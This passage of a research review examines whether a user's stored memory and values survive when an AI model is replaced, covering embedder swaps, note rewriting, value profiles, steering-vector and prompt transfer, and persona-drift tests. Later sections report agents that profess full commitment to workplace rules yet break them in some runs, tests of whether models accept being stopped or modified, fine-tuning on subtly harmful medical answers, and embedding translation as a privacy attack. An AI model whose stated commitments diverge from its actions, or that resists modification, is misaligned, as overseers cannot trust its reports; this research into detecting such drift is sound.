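Stored text can also become harder to find. A separate model called an embedder turns each passage and each question into a vector, and the software fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The model that reads the passages receives only their text, so replacing it does not affect the search. Replacing the embedder requires new vectors for every passage, because the old and new ones are not comparable.

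Goyal and Ray replaced version 1.0 of an embedder with version 1.5. Both produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a database accepts a mixture without reporting an error. With the old vectors, the readers answered 42.6% of the questions correctly. Converting all the vectors to the new version raised this by 11.90 points, but converting half raised it by only 4.96. The shortfall of about 7 points exceeded the researchers' threshold.

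They describe this as losing nearly 60% of the potential gain. But an operator who had converted half the passages could expect only about half the gain, or 6 points, so mixing the vectors seems to have reduced the gain by about one more point. The two versions were also closely related, and mixing vectors from unrelated embedders could do much worse. For Ruth, the practical danger is that the line about clinicians is still in the store, word for word, but no longer reaches the model.

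### Where the information goes missing, and whether it can come back

To locate the losses, Goyal and Ray asked the same questions under three conditions. The reader first used the store normally, then received the exact stored item that should contain the answer, and finally received the original event. An improvement at the second step suggests that search failed, and an improvement at the third suggests that the event was recorded poorly. Any remaining errors come from the reader or the difficulty of the question.

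With notes, readers gave wrong answers 58.4% of the time. Writing the notes accounted for 46.7 percentage points of this (80% of the errors), searching them for 3.6, and the reader for the remaining 8.1. With retrieved passages, search caused 81% of the errors instead. These shares cover all errors, including those a model makes with its own notes, not only those added by changing models.

Rewording the notes for the new model did not help, as would be expected if the main problem is missing content. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes and by 4.2 points when Llama rewrote Qwen's. The second attempt was incomplete, and Llama dropped exact codes in 46% of its rewrites.

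The researchers then tried to repair the stores, counting a repair as successful if it restored 90% of the accuracy the new model would have had with a fresh store. Neither model succeeded for any of the 48 histories when it worked only from the inherited notes. With the original history available, Qwen succeeded for 34 of them, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama succeeded for none, because it reached its output limit every time before finishing. Repairs that used the history were on average 8.9 points more accurate than those that did not, a difference that passed the threshold.

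Llama's failures show that a repair can do harm. Llama answered more questions with Qwen's unchanged notes than with its own, so the operator would apparently have done better to keep Qwen's. The other formats were much easier to repair. Computing new vectors for the passages and refilling the fixed schema both worked for every history. The new vectors cost about one cent per history, and refilling the schema cost almost nothing.

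Some companies already offer ways to move a memory. Goyal and Ray cite Anthropic's feature for importing and exporting Claude's memory, as well as tools from the vector database companies Pinecone and Weaviate for importing records and migrating indexes. They note that these usually lack a controlled measurement of how much a move reduces accuracy. Their repair results suggest that it matters a great deal whether an export contains the original conversations or only notes about them. A new assistant that receives only notes would have to ask Ruth about anything the old one left out. It could write its own notes if it had the conversations, but Ruth would have to hand over everything she ever discussed, which someone who puts privacy first might well refuse to do. Neither kind of file contains the old model's way of applying the notes.

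### From facts to values

The study tests whether a model can recall facts, but following Ruth's values takes more than recall. A question about a project's deadline has one correct answer, which is either in the store or not. Even with every relevant note, a model needs judgment to decide whether to send her medication list to a new cardiologist. Goyal and Ray acknowledge that facts, preferences and decisions may fail in different ways, and that subjective conversations could bring other difficulties.

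Omissions may be more dangerous with values than with facts. A reader whose notes lack a random code cannot produce the right answer, and a wrong code is easy to detect. But if the notes record that Ruth dislikes sharing data and omit the exception for clinicians, the reader can still make a decision and justify it from the notes, and nothing in its answer would reveal the omission.

The fixed schema's success is also hard to transfer to values. Goyal and Ray derived its fields from the types of event in the histories they used, so it had a place for every fact needed to answer the questions. They also point out that readers used it differently from the notes, by querying a larger store, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. A schema for Ruth might have fields for contacts, location and medical records, each with a list of who may see them. Two models could copy those entries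 equally well, but if a neighbor asks to point a doorbell camera at her front path, the schema has no field for that request, and the reader must either guess or ask her.

Combining fields and text may work better than using either alone. Fields could hold the permissions Ruth has stated exactly, and text could hold her reasons, which a model needs in cases the fields do not cover. The study did not test this combination.

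### Writing for many readers

An operator could try to store notes in a form that suits any model, instead of repairing them after a change. *ROSETTA MEMORY* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places two small language models between the store and the models that use it. One rewrites each new note before storing it, and the other rewrites the stored text for whichever model will read it. Both receive a short description of the model concerned, including its family, size and preferred reading style.

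The researchers trained this system on questions that require combining several facts, with different models handling different steps. They kept the 30% of attempts that produced the best answers and trained the two rewriters to imitate them. They used the models that had so far gained least over plain storage more often in training, so that the system would not help only the models that were easiest to help.

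In one example, the question was which of two films had the younger director. GPT-5.4-mini had noted one director's birth year and that it still needed to look up the other's. The stored version kept both directors and both years but dropped most of the uncertainty. For GPT-5.4-nano, the system produced a terse list, while a version of Claude with reasoning switched on received instructions to connect each film to its director and compare the dates.

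The system scored 65.8, 61.0 and 34.2 on three sets of questions, using a standard 0-to-100 measure of how closely answers match the correct ones. The best of ten alternatives scored 55.2, 51.4 and 21.5. Two of the sets had fewer than 70 questions. Much of the benefit depended on knowing the model, since replacing the individual descriptions with a single shared one lowered the first score to 46.0, below the 53.1 from keeping everything.

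Yang and colleagues also had seven models read one another's notes. Without rewriting, models scored 13.7 points higher with their own notes on one set of questions and 25.9 points higher on another, much larger gaps than the 1.7 points in Goyal and Ray's results. With rewriting, the advantage disappeared. Yang and colleagues' comparison used only 34 questions per set, and the two studies use different scores, but the tasks may also explain part of the difference. Goyal and Ray's writers summarized a complete history, while Yang and colleagues' writers recorded progress on an unsolved question and were told not to state the answer. A reminder of what to look up next may be most useful to the model that planned the step. If so, notes about a half-finished errand for Ruth would lose more of their usefulness when the model changes than notes about what she wants in general.

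The system also worked with models it had not seen in training, given only their descriptions. As the researchers replaced up to six of the original models with new ones, it kept the highest score in every case on one set of questions and in most cases on another. In a test of the least favorable combinations of models, it improved the worst result for only four of six readers on one set and three of six on the other.

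Its failures are directly relevant to profiles that record values, which the researchers did not test. The first rewriter sometimes stored a conclusion in place of the evidence. For example, a note might record that Ruth distrusts technology when she had only refused one app. The second sometimes shortened the text so much that it lost a fact linking two others. Shortening could easily remove an exception such as the one for clinicians, and Ruth would have trouble noticing because she can read and correct the stored profile, but the model acts on a rewritten version she has never seen.

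## Values stored as numbers

Software can copy a list of numbers exactly, whereas rewriting a note can lose Ruth's exception for clinicians. But the copy is useful only if the numbers mean the same thing in the next model, which depends on what defines their axes. The axes of a Schwartz profile come from a psychological theory, so a score for security refers to security on any model. A learned user vector or a steering vector has axes that exist only inside one model, so moving it to another requires a translation. Attempts to find one have had mixed results.

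### Scores on named scales

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had models give advice to people with known Schwartz profiles. The profiles came from 959 Americans who answered a 57-item questionnaire covering the 19 refined values. Each person's score for a value was relative to their own average, so a positive score means the value matters more to them than their other values do on average. The researchers then chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible.

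Ruth's ten scores average 3.85. Relative to that average, self-direction and benevolence are at +1.65, security is at +1.15 and power is at −2.35. Few of these values are relevant to any one request, so the method has a language model label each value as central to the request (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). It then multiplies each label by the person's score to get a priority. The two values with the highest priorities go into the prompt with their definitions, along with relevant values that the person ranks low.

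Suppose Ruth asks whether to let her daughter follow her location. If the labeling model marks self-direction and security as central and benevolence as partly relevant, the priorities are 1.65 for self-direction, 1.15 for security and 0.83 for benevolence, and the prompt includes self-direction and security. If a different labeling model marked benevolence as central and security as partly relevant, the priorities would be 1.65 for self-direction, 1.65 for benevolence and 0.58 for security, and benevolence would replace security in the prompt. Ruth could therefore get different advice even though her scores mean the same thing in both cases.

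The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly each reply expressed each value. They then computed the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's scores. A correlation of 1 means the values are in the same order in both, and one near 0 means there is no relation.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
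| All 19 values | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Selected values only | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The profiles helped on all three models, and selecting the relevant values always helped more than listing all of them. The full profile raised the correlation by 0.30 in Qwen but by only about 0.15 in the other two. It also lowered another model's rating of the replies' logic, from 4.07 to 2.90 out of 5 in Qwen and from 4.00 to 3.64 in Llama. An operator who moved Ruth's scores from Llama to Qwen might therefore get advice that reflected her priorities better but was less well reasoned. The study measured fidelity to the profile and did not test transfer, so its figures do not show how often two models would give the same person the same advice.

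The benefit also varied between people. With the full profile, Llama's correlation was 0.42 for people who ranked preserving nature first and only 0.04 for those who ranked dominance first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models more easily express values close to their own cautious and prosocial defaults. If so, changing models would be riskier for people whose priorities conflict with those defaults, because they depend more on how strongly the new model responds to the profile.

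Human readers noticed a smaller effect than one might expect from these correlations. On a six-point scale, they rated the selected values at 4.62 in personalized replies and 4.44 in ordinary ones.

Named scores avoid the problem of undefined axes, but the model receives them as words. The full-profile prompt turned each number into a label such as "Strongly prioritizes" and added a definition, which each model then had to interpret. Llama's best result, 0.52, came from combining the selected values with a small set of extra weights trained to express each one. Those weights fit only the model they were trained for, so an operator could keep Ruth's scores after an upgrade but would have to train the weights again.

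### Why the same number of entries is not enough

Storing values as numbers causes problems when the model itself defines the axes. For example, suppose a source model represents each user with two numbers, the first for caution with personal data and the second for how much the user likes warm replies. Ruth's vector is (0.9, 0.2).

The target model has learned the same two concepts, but its axes are turned by 90 degrees. It represents caution by the direction (0, 1) and warmth by the direction (−1, 0). To find how cautious a vector is, one multiplies its entries by those of the caution direction and adds the results. For Ruth's unchanged vector, this gives

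caution = 0.9 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
warmth = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.9.

The target therefore treats Ruth as someone who cares little about her data and dislikes warmth. The correct vector in the target is (−0.2, 0.9), which anyone who knew the rotation could calculate.

The rotation preserves the relations between users. If another user has the vector (0.1, 0.8) in the source, the rotation turns it into (−0.8, 0.1), and the angle between the two users' vectors stays the same. Methods for moving vectors rely on this by finding relations that both models share and using them to work out the translation.

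In models with thousands of dimensions, copying a vector rarely reverses a preference this neatly. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A vector copied without translation is therefore more likely to have an irrelevant effect than the opposite of the intended one.

### Soft prompts copied between BERT and RoBERTa

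Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, tried copying soft prompts directly between BERT and RoBERTa, two very old language models. They used 41 prompts, one for each kind of fact. Each prompt consisted of five learned vectors that made a model complete facts, such as the city where Dante was born.

The smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa both use 768 dimensions, so each can take prompts trained for the other. BERT answered 50.6% of questions correctly with its own prompts, and RoBERTa answered 46.2% correctly with its own. With prompts copied from the other model, each answered about 0.1% correctly. Between the larger versions, copied prompts gave 0.5% correct answers from RoBERTa to BERT and 6.3% from BERT to RoBERTa.

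Replacing each vector with the word whose own vector is closest produces text that any model can read, but the text fails to reproduce the prompt's effect even in the original model. When the researchers did this to the smaller BERT's prompts and gave the words back to the same BERT, accuracy fell to 12.9%. The prompts' effect came from vectors that lay between those of words, and no nearby word reproduced it. A learned vector for Ruth might likewise have no short description with the same effect.

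Wu and colleagues did better by computing the cosine between each vector and each of 8,192 tokens that both models share. They then searched the target model, without needing examples of the task, for a vector with a similar pattern of cosines and adjusted its scale to match the target's ordinary word vectors.

Translating the vectors raised accuracy from 0.1% to 31.3% when prompts moved from the smaller RoBERTa to the smaller BERT, and to 17.7% in the other direction. Prompts written by people in ordinary words scored 30.6% in BERT and 20.5% in RoBERTa. The translated vectors were about as useful as plain text, but they lost much of the advantage of vectors trained for the model itself.

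Prompts from the larger RoBERTa transferred worst, with accuracy between about 3% and 12% on other models. Wu and colleagues suggest that many different vectors can do the same job in a more expressive model, so the one training finds is more specific to that model. These prompts encode tasks such as naming birthplaces, and vectors that encode a person's preferences may behave differently. But if the explanation is right, vectors could become harder to transfer as the models they were trained on become more capable.

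### The PUMA adapter

*Don't Start Over* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a service that stores a separate soft prompt for each user and then replaces the model. Retraining every prompt is expensive, so the paper's method, PUMA (Prompt-level User Migration Adapter), trains one network to convert all the old prompts into new ones.

The starting point is a source model with fixed weights and one learned vector per user. The model receives the vector with a description of a film, for example, and predicts that user's rating. After the switch, a small network called an adapter converts the old vector to the size the target needs. Training changes only the adapter and the output layer for ratings. In symbols, it chooses the adapter's weights θ to minimize

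Σ loss(M′(A_θ(p_u), item), actual response),

where p_u is the old vector of user u, A_θ is the adapter, M′ is the target model and the sum covers the recorded ratings or clicks. Nothing in this objective compares M′ with the source model. It rewards predictions that match what people did, which is fidelity to their behavior, and it allows the new model to disagree with the old one whenever that reduces the error.

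Training the adapter on a small sample of users saves computing time. PUMA groups users with similar vectors so that the sample covers different tastes. It then subdivides each group according to how much users' past responses varied. Someone who uses the whole rating scale for films is harder to predict than someone who gives every film five stars. PUMA samples across this range but takes more users from the middle.

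Zhao and colleagues used three datasets: film and television ratings from about 30,000 Amazon customers, local business ratings from about 33,000 Yelp users, and news article clicks from 50,000 readers in a collection called MIND. In the main test, they moved the vectors from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. For ratings, the table gives a typical error in stars, so lower is better. For news, it gives the probability that the model ranks an article a reader clicked above one the reader ignored, so higher is better and random ranking would score 0.5.

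| Model and user vectors | Amazon error | Yelp error | News ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, original vectors | 0.9438 | 1.2005 | 0.5312 |
| Target model, random vectors | 1.2352 | 1.6671 | 0.4883 |
| Target model, all vectors retrained | 0.9414 | 1.1994 | 0.5289 |
| Target model, migrated vectors | 0.9135 | 1.1073 | 0.6552 |

When the adapter learned from all users, migration beat full retraining on all three datasets, with an error of 0.9135 on Amazon. With a carefully chosen sample of 2,000 users, the Amazon error was 0.9315, still slightly better than retraining, and training took about half an hour instead of 24 hours. A random sample of the same size gave a higher error of 0.9419. The reported saving of up to 98% applies to the run with 2,000 users, not the slower run with all users.

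### Carried preferences or new training

The migrated vectors outperformed the originals. On the news data, the original vectors ranked articles only slightly better than chance, at 0.5312, and retraining on the larger model did not help. Migration raised the figure to 0.6552. Translation can preserve what the old vectors contained, but it seems unlikely to explain an improvement this large on its own, since new vectors trained for the same target showed no such gain.

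The adapter's training is a likely source. It has 88 million adjustable numbers and was trained on everyone's records together. In full retraining, each Amazon customer's vector was learned mainly from that customer's roughly 39 ratings. The adapter could learn patterns that help with all users, such as how to make the target model favor popular articles. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that one shared mapping generalizes better than thousands of vectors learned separately. This makes PUMA a good way to train a recommender, but it remains unclear how much of any one person's preferences carried over to the target model.

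The comparison with random vectors shows that some training is necessary, but not whether the gain comes from the old vectors or from training the adapter, because the random vectors went into the target without an adapter. Zhao and colleagues could test this by shuffling the old vectors among users, either before or after training the adapter. If they shuffled before training, any remaining success would have to come from the new training, since the vectors would serve only as arbitrary labels for people. If they shuffled after training, a small rise in error would mean that the adapter had mostly learned things that apply to everyone. They report neither test, nor one in which the adapter learns from random vectors, so target calibration could account for much of the gain.

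Some of their other results suggest that the old vectors matter. Under the same training procedure, vectors from a strong source model generally migrated better than vectors from a weak one. With Phi-3 as the target, combining each user's vectors from Llama and StableLM gave an error of 0.9217, compared with 0.9293 from Llama alone and 0.9380 from StableLM alone. If the adapter used the old vectors only as labels, the choice of source would probably matter less.

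A test of repeated migration is harder to interpret. The researchers moved vectors from Llama through Qwen, Gemma and StableLM to Phi-3, using each set of converted vectors as the source for the next step. The error fell from 0.9348 to 0.9277, even though one would expect repeated conversion to lose information. The final model may have been better at the task, or training may have added information along the way. Either would hide a gradual loss of what the first vectors recorded about each person.

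Predicting star ratings is also a limited test of whether a vector holds someone's values. Much of the prediction depends on knowing who rates generously and which films are popular, as Mamie and van den Bergh found with written profiles. A migrated vector for Ruth could correctly record that she gives most things four stars but contain nothing about her views on privacy. The same doubt would apply to reward models that represent each person with a learned vector, and testing them after a change of base model would require the same shuffled controls.

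### Steering vectors and a shared vocabulary

PUMA learns its translation from people's behavior. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Emb2Emb, which instead learns its translation from vocabulary alone, so examples of the desired behavior in the target cannot explain its success.

At the end of its calculation, a language model compares the final activations with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches become the likeliest continuations. Two models with the same vocabulary therefore contain two vectors for each token. Emb2Emb samples 100,000 tokens and finds the matrix A that brings the source's vectors as close as possible to the target's, by minimizing

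Σ ‖A s_i − t_i‖²,

where s_i and t_i are the vectors of token i in the source and the target. The matrix can connect models with different numbers of dimensions. To move a steering vector v, an engineer multiplies it by A and adds the result to the target's activations, scaled by a chosen strength.

Lee and colleagues explain that a map fitted to the model's last step can work for vectors added much earlier because each layer adds its output to the existing activations instead of replacing them. Part of a vector added in a middle layer therefore reaches the last step, where it makes some tokens more likely. The tokens closest to a steering vector often reflect its purpose. For a vector that makes a model prefer immediate rewards, they included "simpler" and "immediate" after the vector was moved from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a 3-billion-parameter one.

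Researchers moved vectors for seven behaviors between Llama 3 models, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to let people change the model's goals. They tested each vector with two-choice questions, such as whether to take a million dollars today or a billion in a year. Strengthening a transferred vector usually changed the 8-billion-parameter model's answers in a similar way to strengthening the model's own vector. Vectors that reduce toxic language also transferred between versions of GPT-2, usually with effects close to those of vectors made for the target model.

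The strength still has to suit the target model. The researchers used a scale of 20 for the three smaller GPT-2 models and 4 for the largest. If Ruth's operator moved a vector for caution with personal data and kept the old strength, the assistant might hardly change or might start refusing everything.

Lee and colleagues moved vectors only between models of different sizes within one family, which share a vocabulary and probably much of their training data. Models from different suppliers lack these advantages. Even models in the same family may not be similar enough. In Gemma 2, the relations between token vectors differed considerably between sizes, and the researchers could not explain why because they lacked details of its training.

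### Model stitching

Model stitching learns to translate between two models using their activations, the numbers that steering changes. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary internet text through two models and recorded the activations at a chosen layer of each. They trained two maps, one in each direction, to predict one model's activations from the other's. Each map multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. An extra penalty encourages the two maps to undo each other.

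With such a map, one model's first layers can pass their output to another model's later layers. The hybrid's error in predicting the next token shows how much of that output the second model can use. When the first layers came from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the later layers from the 9-billion-parameter one, the error was 39% higher than the larger model's own and also higher than the smaller model's. In the opposite direction, it was 8% higher than the smaller model's.

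Translating the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's error by less than 1%, even though the large model had performed poorly with the same translation. Successfully converting a vector back is therefore weak evidence that it works in the target model.

The researchers also transferred steering vectors that make a model reply in a different language. They calculated each vector from 100 pairs of English and translated passages, and tested it on 163 prompts that did not mention the language of the reply. On average, the transferred vectors made the model reply in the intended language, but most either worked about as well as the target model's own vectors or hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions generally gave weaker results.

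Another experiment, by Chen, Merullo and colleagues, gives a clue about which vectors are likely to transfer. They used a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, and gave a model sentences along with rewritten versions that kept the grammar but changed the subject matter. They classed features that responded to every version as structural, such as one that detects the last comma in a list, and features that responded to only some versions as semantic, such as one for food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly.

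Caution about personal data would presumably be a semantic feature. If it followed the same pattern, the operator could infer little about Ruth's steering vector from a good average result for others, and would have to test hers separately. The sorting was noisy because another language model wrote the altered sentences. The comparison also used two small GPT-2 models.

Model size also limits what a linear map can transfer. A map from a model with 2,000 dimensions to one with 4,000 can reach at most 2,000 of them, and a map in the other direction has to discard at least half. The researchers suggest that larger models may use many of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. A distinction such as sharing data with clinicians but not with apps might have its own direction in a large model but not in a smaller, cheaper replacement.

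### How far models share a space of personas

The stitching experiments compared models from the same family. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a common structure in the personas of three models from different companies (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They told each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a teenager and a ghost, and had it answer the same 240 questions with five versions of each role's instructions. They then averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role to get a vector for that role.

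They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. To compare a direction across models, they measured how closely each role's vector aligned with it and correlated the results. This avoids the problem with comparing raw coordinates that the rotation example shows.

The first direction was nearly the same in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with correlations above 0.92. Roles close to the model's normal behavior, such as a reviewer or a consultant, lie at one end, and fanciful ones, such as a bard or a ghost, toward the other. The second direction had a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. The third had a correlation of 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to theirs.

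The direction these models share most clearly thus measures how far a character is from their usual assistant. This distance is of little use for describing Ruth, because a retired nurse who protects her privacy and one who posts her whole life online are presumably about equally far from a ghost. The difference between them would have to appear in the later directions, which are less similar across the models, or in details that this analysis does not capture.

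Even the shared direction affects models differently. When the researchers steered the models away from the assistant end, a small push made them readier to adopt another identity completely, and a larger one often produced a mystical or theatrical style. The balance between these effects varied by model. The default assistants also differed in character. The traits closest to Gemma's included "calm" and "methodical", while Llama's included "patient" and "diplomatic". A vector that added the same amount of warmth to both would therefore be applied to different starting characters.

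Lu and colleagues compared these spaces without moving a vector from one model to another. Their approach suggests that an operator could record how similar Ruth's persona is to each of several hundred roles, instead of storing its coordinates, and then rebuild the persona on each model from that description. The weaker agreement on the later directions is a reason to doubt that this description would capture what matters to her.

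### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and vec2vec

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues formulated in 2024, holds that models will become more alike as they improve. Models that learn from enough data about the same world should arrive at similar internal structures, because the structure comes from the world and not from the model. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) illustrates this with the sentences "I love your dog" and "I love my cat", whose similarity should depend little on which model is used to compare them. If all such similarities were exactly the same across models, one model's vectors would be a rotated copy of another's, as in the two-dimensional example.

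Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, make the stronger claim that the translation can be learned without any pairs of vectors known to represent the same text. Their method, vec2vec, works with the embedders that search software uses. It takes vectors from two embedders that have processed different texts, converts both sets into a common space, and then converts each set into the other embedder's space.

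Without matching pairs, training has to rely on indirect signs of a good translation. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translation is adjusted to make this harder. A vector translated there and back should return close to its starting point, and passages that were similar before translation should remain similar afterwards.

In the main test, the researchers translated vectors of encyclopedia passages and search questions, then looked for the closest match among 8,192 real vectors from the target embedder. Between the embedders Granite and GTR, the closest match was the right passage 99% of the time, while untranslated vectors did no better than random guesses. This is strong evidence that the two embedders share a structure. Some other pairs are weaker evidence because they were compatible from the start. For example, the closest E5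 match to an untranslated GTE vector was already right essentially every time, and translating with vec2vec did no better.

The results depended on the kind of text. The translator was trained on general questions and answers, then also tested on patient records. For vectors moved from GTR to E5, the average cosine between the translated vector and the correct one was 0.83 on general text and 0.82 on the records. But the share of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%, and on average about 1,400 other records were closer to the translated vector than the correct record was.

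Patient records resemble one another, so a translated vector can be close to the correct one and just as close to hundreds of others. The same could happen with people. A translated vector for Ruth might have a cosine of 0.82 with the correct one and still describe a typical retired woman better than it describes her. Between the embedders GTE and Stella, however, translation still matched every patient record correctly.

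Dar's later work supports the idea of a shared structure, but Dar criticizes vec2vec as computationally demanding and unstable. Jha and colleagues trained it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. Dar's alternative groups each embedder's vectors into clusters, matches clusters across embedders by their relations to the other clusters, and fits a map close to a rotation. It then improves the map by repeatedly pairing each translated vector with its neighbors. Dar reports equal or better alignment from 60,000 examples instead of 2 million, on an ordinary processor. If this result holds, much of the difference between these embedders is little more than a rotation.

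Translation also creates a privacy risk, and Jha and colleagues studied it partly as a form of attack. Someone who steals a database of vectors from an unknown embedder can convert them into vectors for one they know and recover information about the original texts, such as the subject of an email. Storing Ruth's history as numbers would therefore not keep it private.

### Similar texts and opposite decisions

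Embedders place passages with similar meanings close together, which often means passages about similar subjects. "Ruth shares her medication list with new doctors" and "Ruth does not share her medication list with new doctors" have nearly the same subject but require opposite decisions. A translation could keep both sentences close to everything else about Ruth's medicines but lose the small difference that determines what her assistant does.

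If a translated vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct vector and both have length 1, the translated vector is 0.8 times the correct one plus an error of length 0.6 at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the error were spread randomly over 768 dimensions, its component along any particular direction would typically be about 0.02, and most decisions would stay the same. But a systematic error could fall mainly on the directions that separate similar cases, and change how those cases are decided. The average cosine would be 0.8 either way, so it doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

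A close match between two models' internal structures is also weak evidence of how strongly either responds to a specification. Lee and colleagues compared base versions of Llama 3 with their instruction-tuned counterparts and found that the relations between token vectors were almost identical, with correlations close to 1. But Zhou and colleagues found that further training often changed the strength of persona effects in the models they studied, which included Llama 3.1. Comparing vectors also wouldn't reveal a difference in the two models' default behavior, which can lead to different decisions even when a specification has the same effect in both.

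## Testing and adapting a specification when the model changes

Two models with similar internal structures can still make different decisions, so an operator who replaces a model has to test how the new one behaves under the specification. Few experiments have changed only the model. Kang and colleagues did this with an AI agent, keeping its persona and memory fixed.

### One persona on three models

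The researchers gave the same text to three open models from different companies: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The text described a workplace assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and included three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. In one, a manager asks the assistant to skip a verification step and it declines. The researchers wrote all of the text themselves, which avoids the problem of model-written notes suiting the model that wrote them.

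The tasks came from PACT, a benchmark by Okamoto and Erol that tests whether workplace assistants follow rules under pressure. Kang and colleagues took one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains and used eight versions of every scenario, 96 items in total. Some versions added urgency, a demand from a manager or an argument that the rule did not apply. In each run, the researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then chose from a list of actions, and the researchers challenged its choice. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and checked the final choice against the correct answers.

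Each model ran under four conditions:

- Baseline, with the persona and memory.
- Reload, which repeated the baseline in a fresh session to measure replication variance.
- Removal, without the persona and memory. The benchmark's own description of the job and its rules stayed in place.
- Anchoring, with an extra note. It told the agent that its backend had been updated and that it should return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift.

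Five repeats of each item gave 480 runs per model and condition, or 5,760 in total. The table shows how often the final choice followed the rules.

| Model | Without persona and memory | With persona and memory | Effect of the text (points) | Difference on reload (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 | 0.8 |

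With the same persona and memory, replacing GLM with Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points, and replacing DeepSeek with Gemma changed it by 2.5. Both changes were statistically significant. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, no more than the variation between repeated runs.

The persona text raised Gemma's compliance and barely changed that of the other two models. Gemma went from complying least often of the three to most often, and GLM went from most often to least. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 2.8 points to 3.3, and no pair of models moved closer together. That increase is too small to show that the text pushed the models apart. But if a persona carried an agent's behavior from one model to another, giving it to all three should have made them more alike, and there is no sign that it did.

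The anchoring note did not significantly change any model's compliance. This is not surprising, because to follow the note the new model had to notice when it departed from the old model's behavior, and it had only three short memories of that behavior to compare with its own. Telling Ruth's assistant to carry on as before would have the same weakness.

These effects are small. A difference of 3.3 points is about 16 runs out of 480. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for the chance of false positives. Correcting for just the three pairs of models would make the difference between DeepSeek and Gemma (confidence interval 0.1 to 5.3 points) non-significant and the difference between GLM and Gemma (0.7 to 6.2) borderline. Gemma's gain of 5.8 points (3.3 to 8.7) is much more secure. The study therefore supports the claim that one text can affect models differently more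 strongly than the claim that two out of three replacements cause drift.

Two features of the test could hide larger differences. The benchmark's prompt already contained the rules, so all three models complied more than 90% of the time even without the persona, which left little room for improvement. The agents also picked from a list of actions, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge may miss differences in how an agent would carry out a task on its own.

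### Stated commitment and action

Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, and average ratings were between 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5 with or without the persona. Yet with the persona and memory, the agents broke the rules in 6.2% of runs with GLM, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 2.9% with Gemma. An operator who only asked the agents about their commitment would have missed this difference between models.

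Every run passed the question about commitment, so the answers did not help predict which agents would break the rules. A harder question, such as one about a particular policy, might have separated the models, but Kang and colleagues did not try one. They cite related work by Cartagena and Teixeira, who found across six leading models that safe behavior in text did not carry over to tool use. Asking Ruth's new assistant whether it will protect her privacy is therefore close to useless. A better test would be to give it a working file-sending tool, ask it for her contacts and record whether it sends them.

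### What a finding of no drift is worth

The small difference between GLM and DeepSeek does not establish that the specification transferred successfully, because its margin of error, from −1.8 to 3.5 points, includes a drift as large as the one between GLM and Gemma. GLM and DeepSeek could also disagree on as many as 11.7% of runs despite their similar totals.

Kaplan's calibrated test has a stated limit on how small a change it can detect, and it covers three tendencies in a model's behavior. Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or influence that its task does not require. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Kaplan ran it on Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and on Llama 3.1 8B,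 which has no separate reasoning stage.

The method begins with a null test, which compares a model with itself to measure how much results vary between repeated runs. Across 40 model versions and settings, two samples from the same version and setting typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% margin of error excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

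A test that reports zero when nothing has changed could still miss a real change. Kaplan therefore created changes of known strength, which he calls doses, by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions with answers and varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He always compared the results with those of a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because any fine-tuning can alter behavior.

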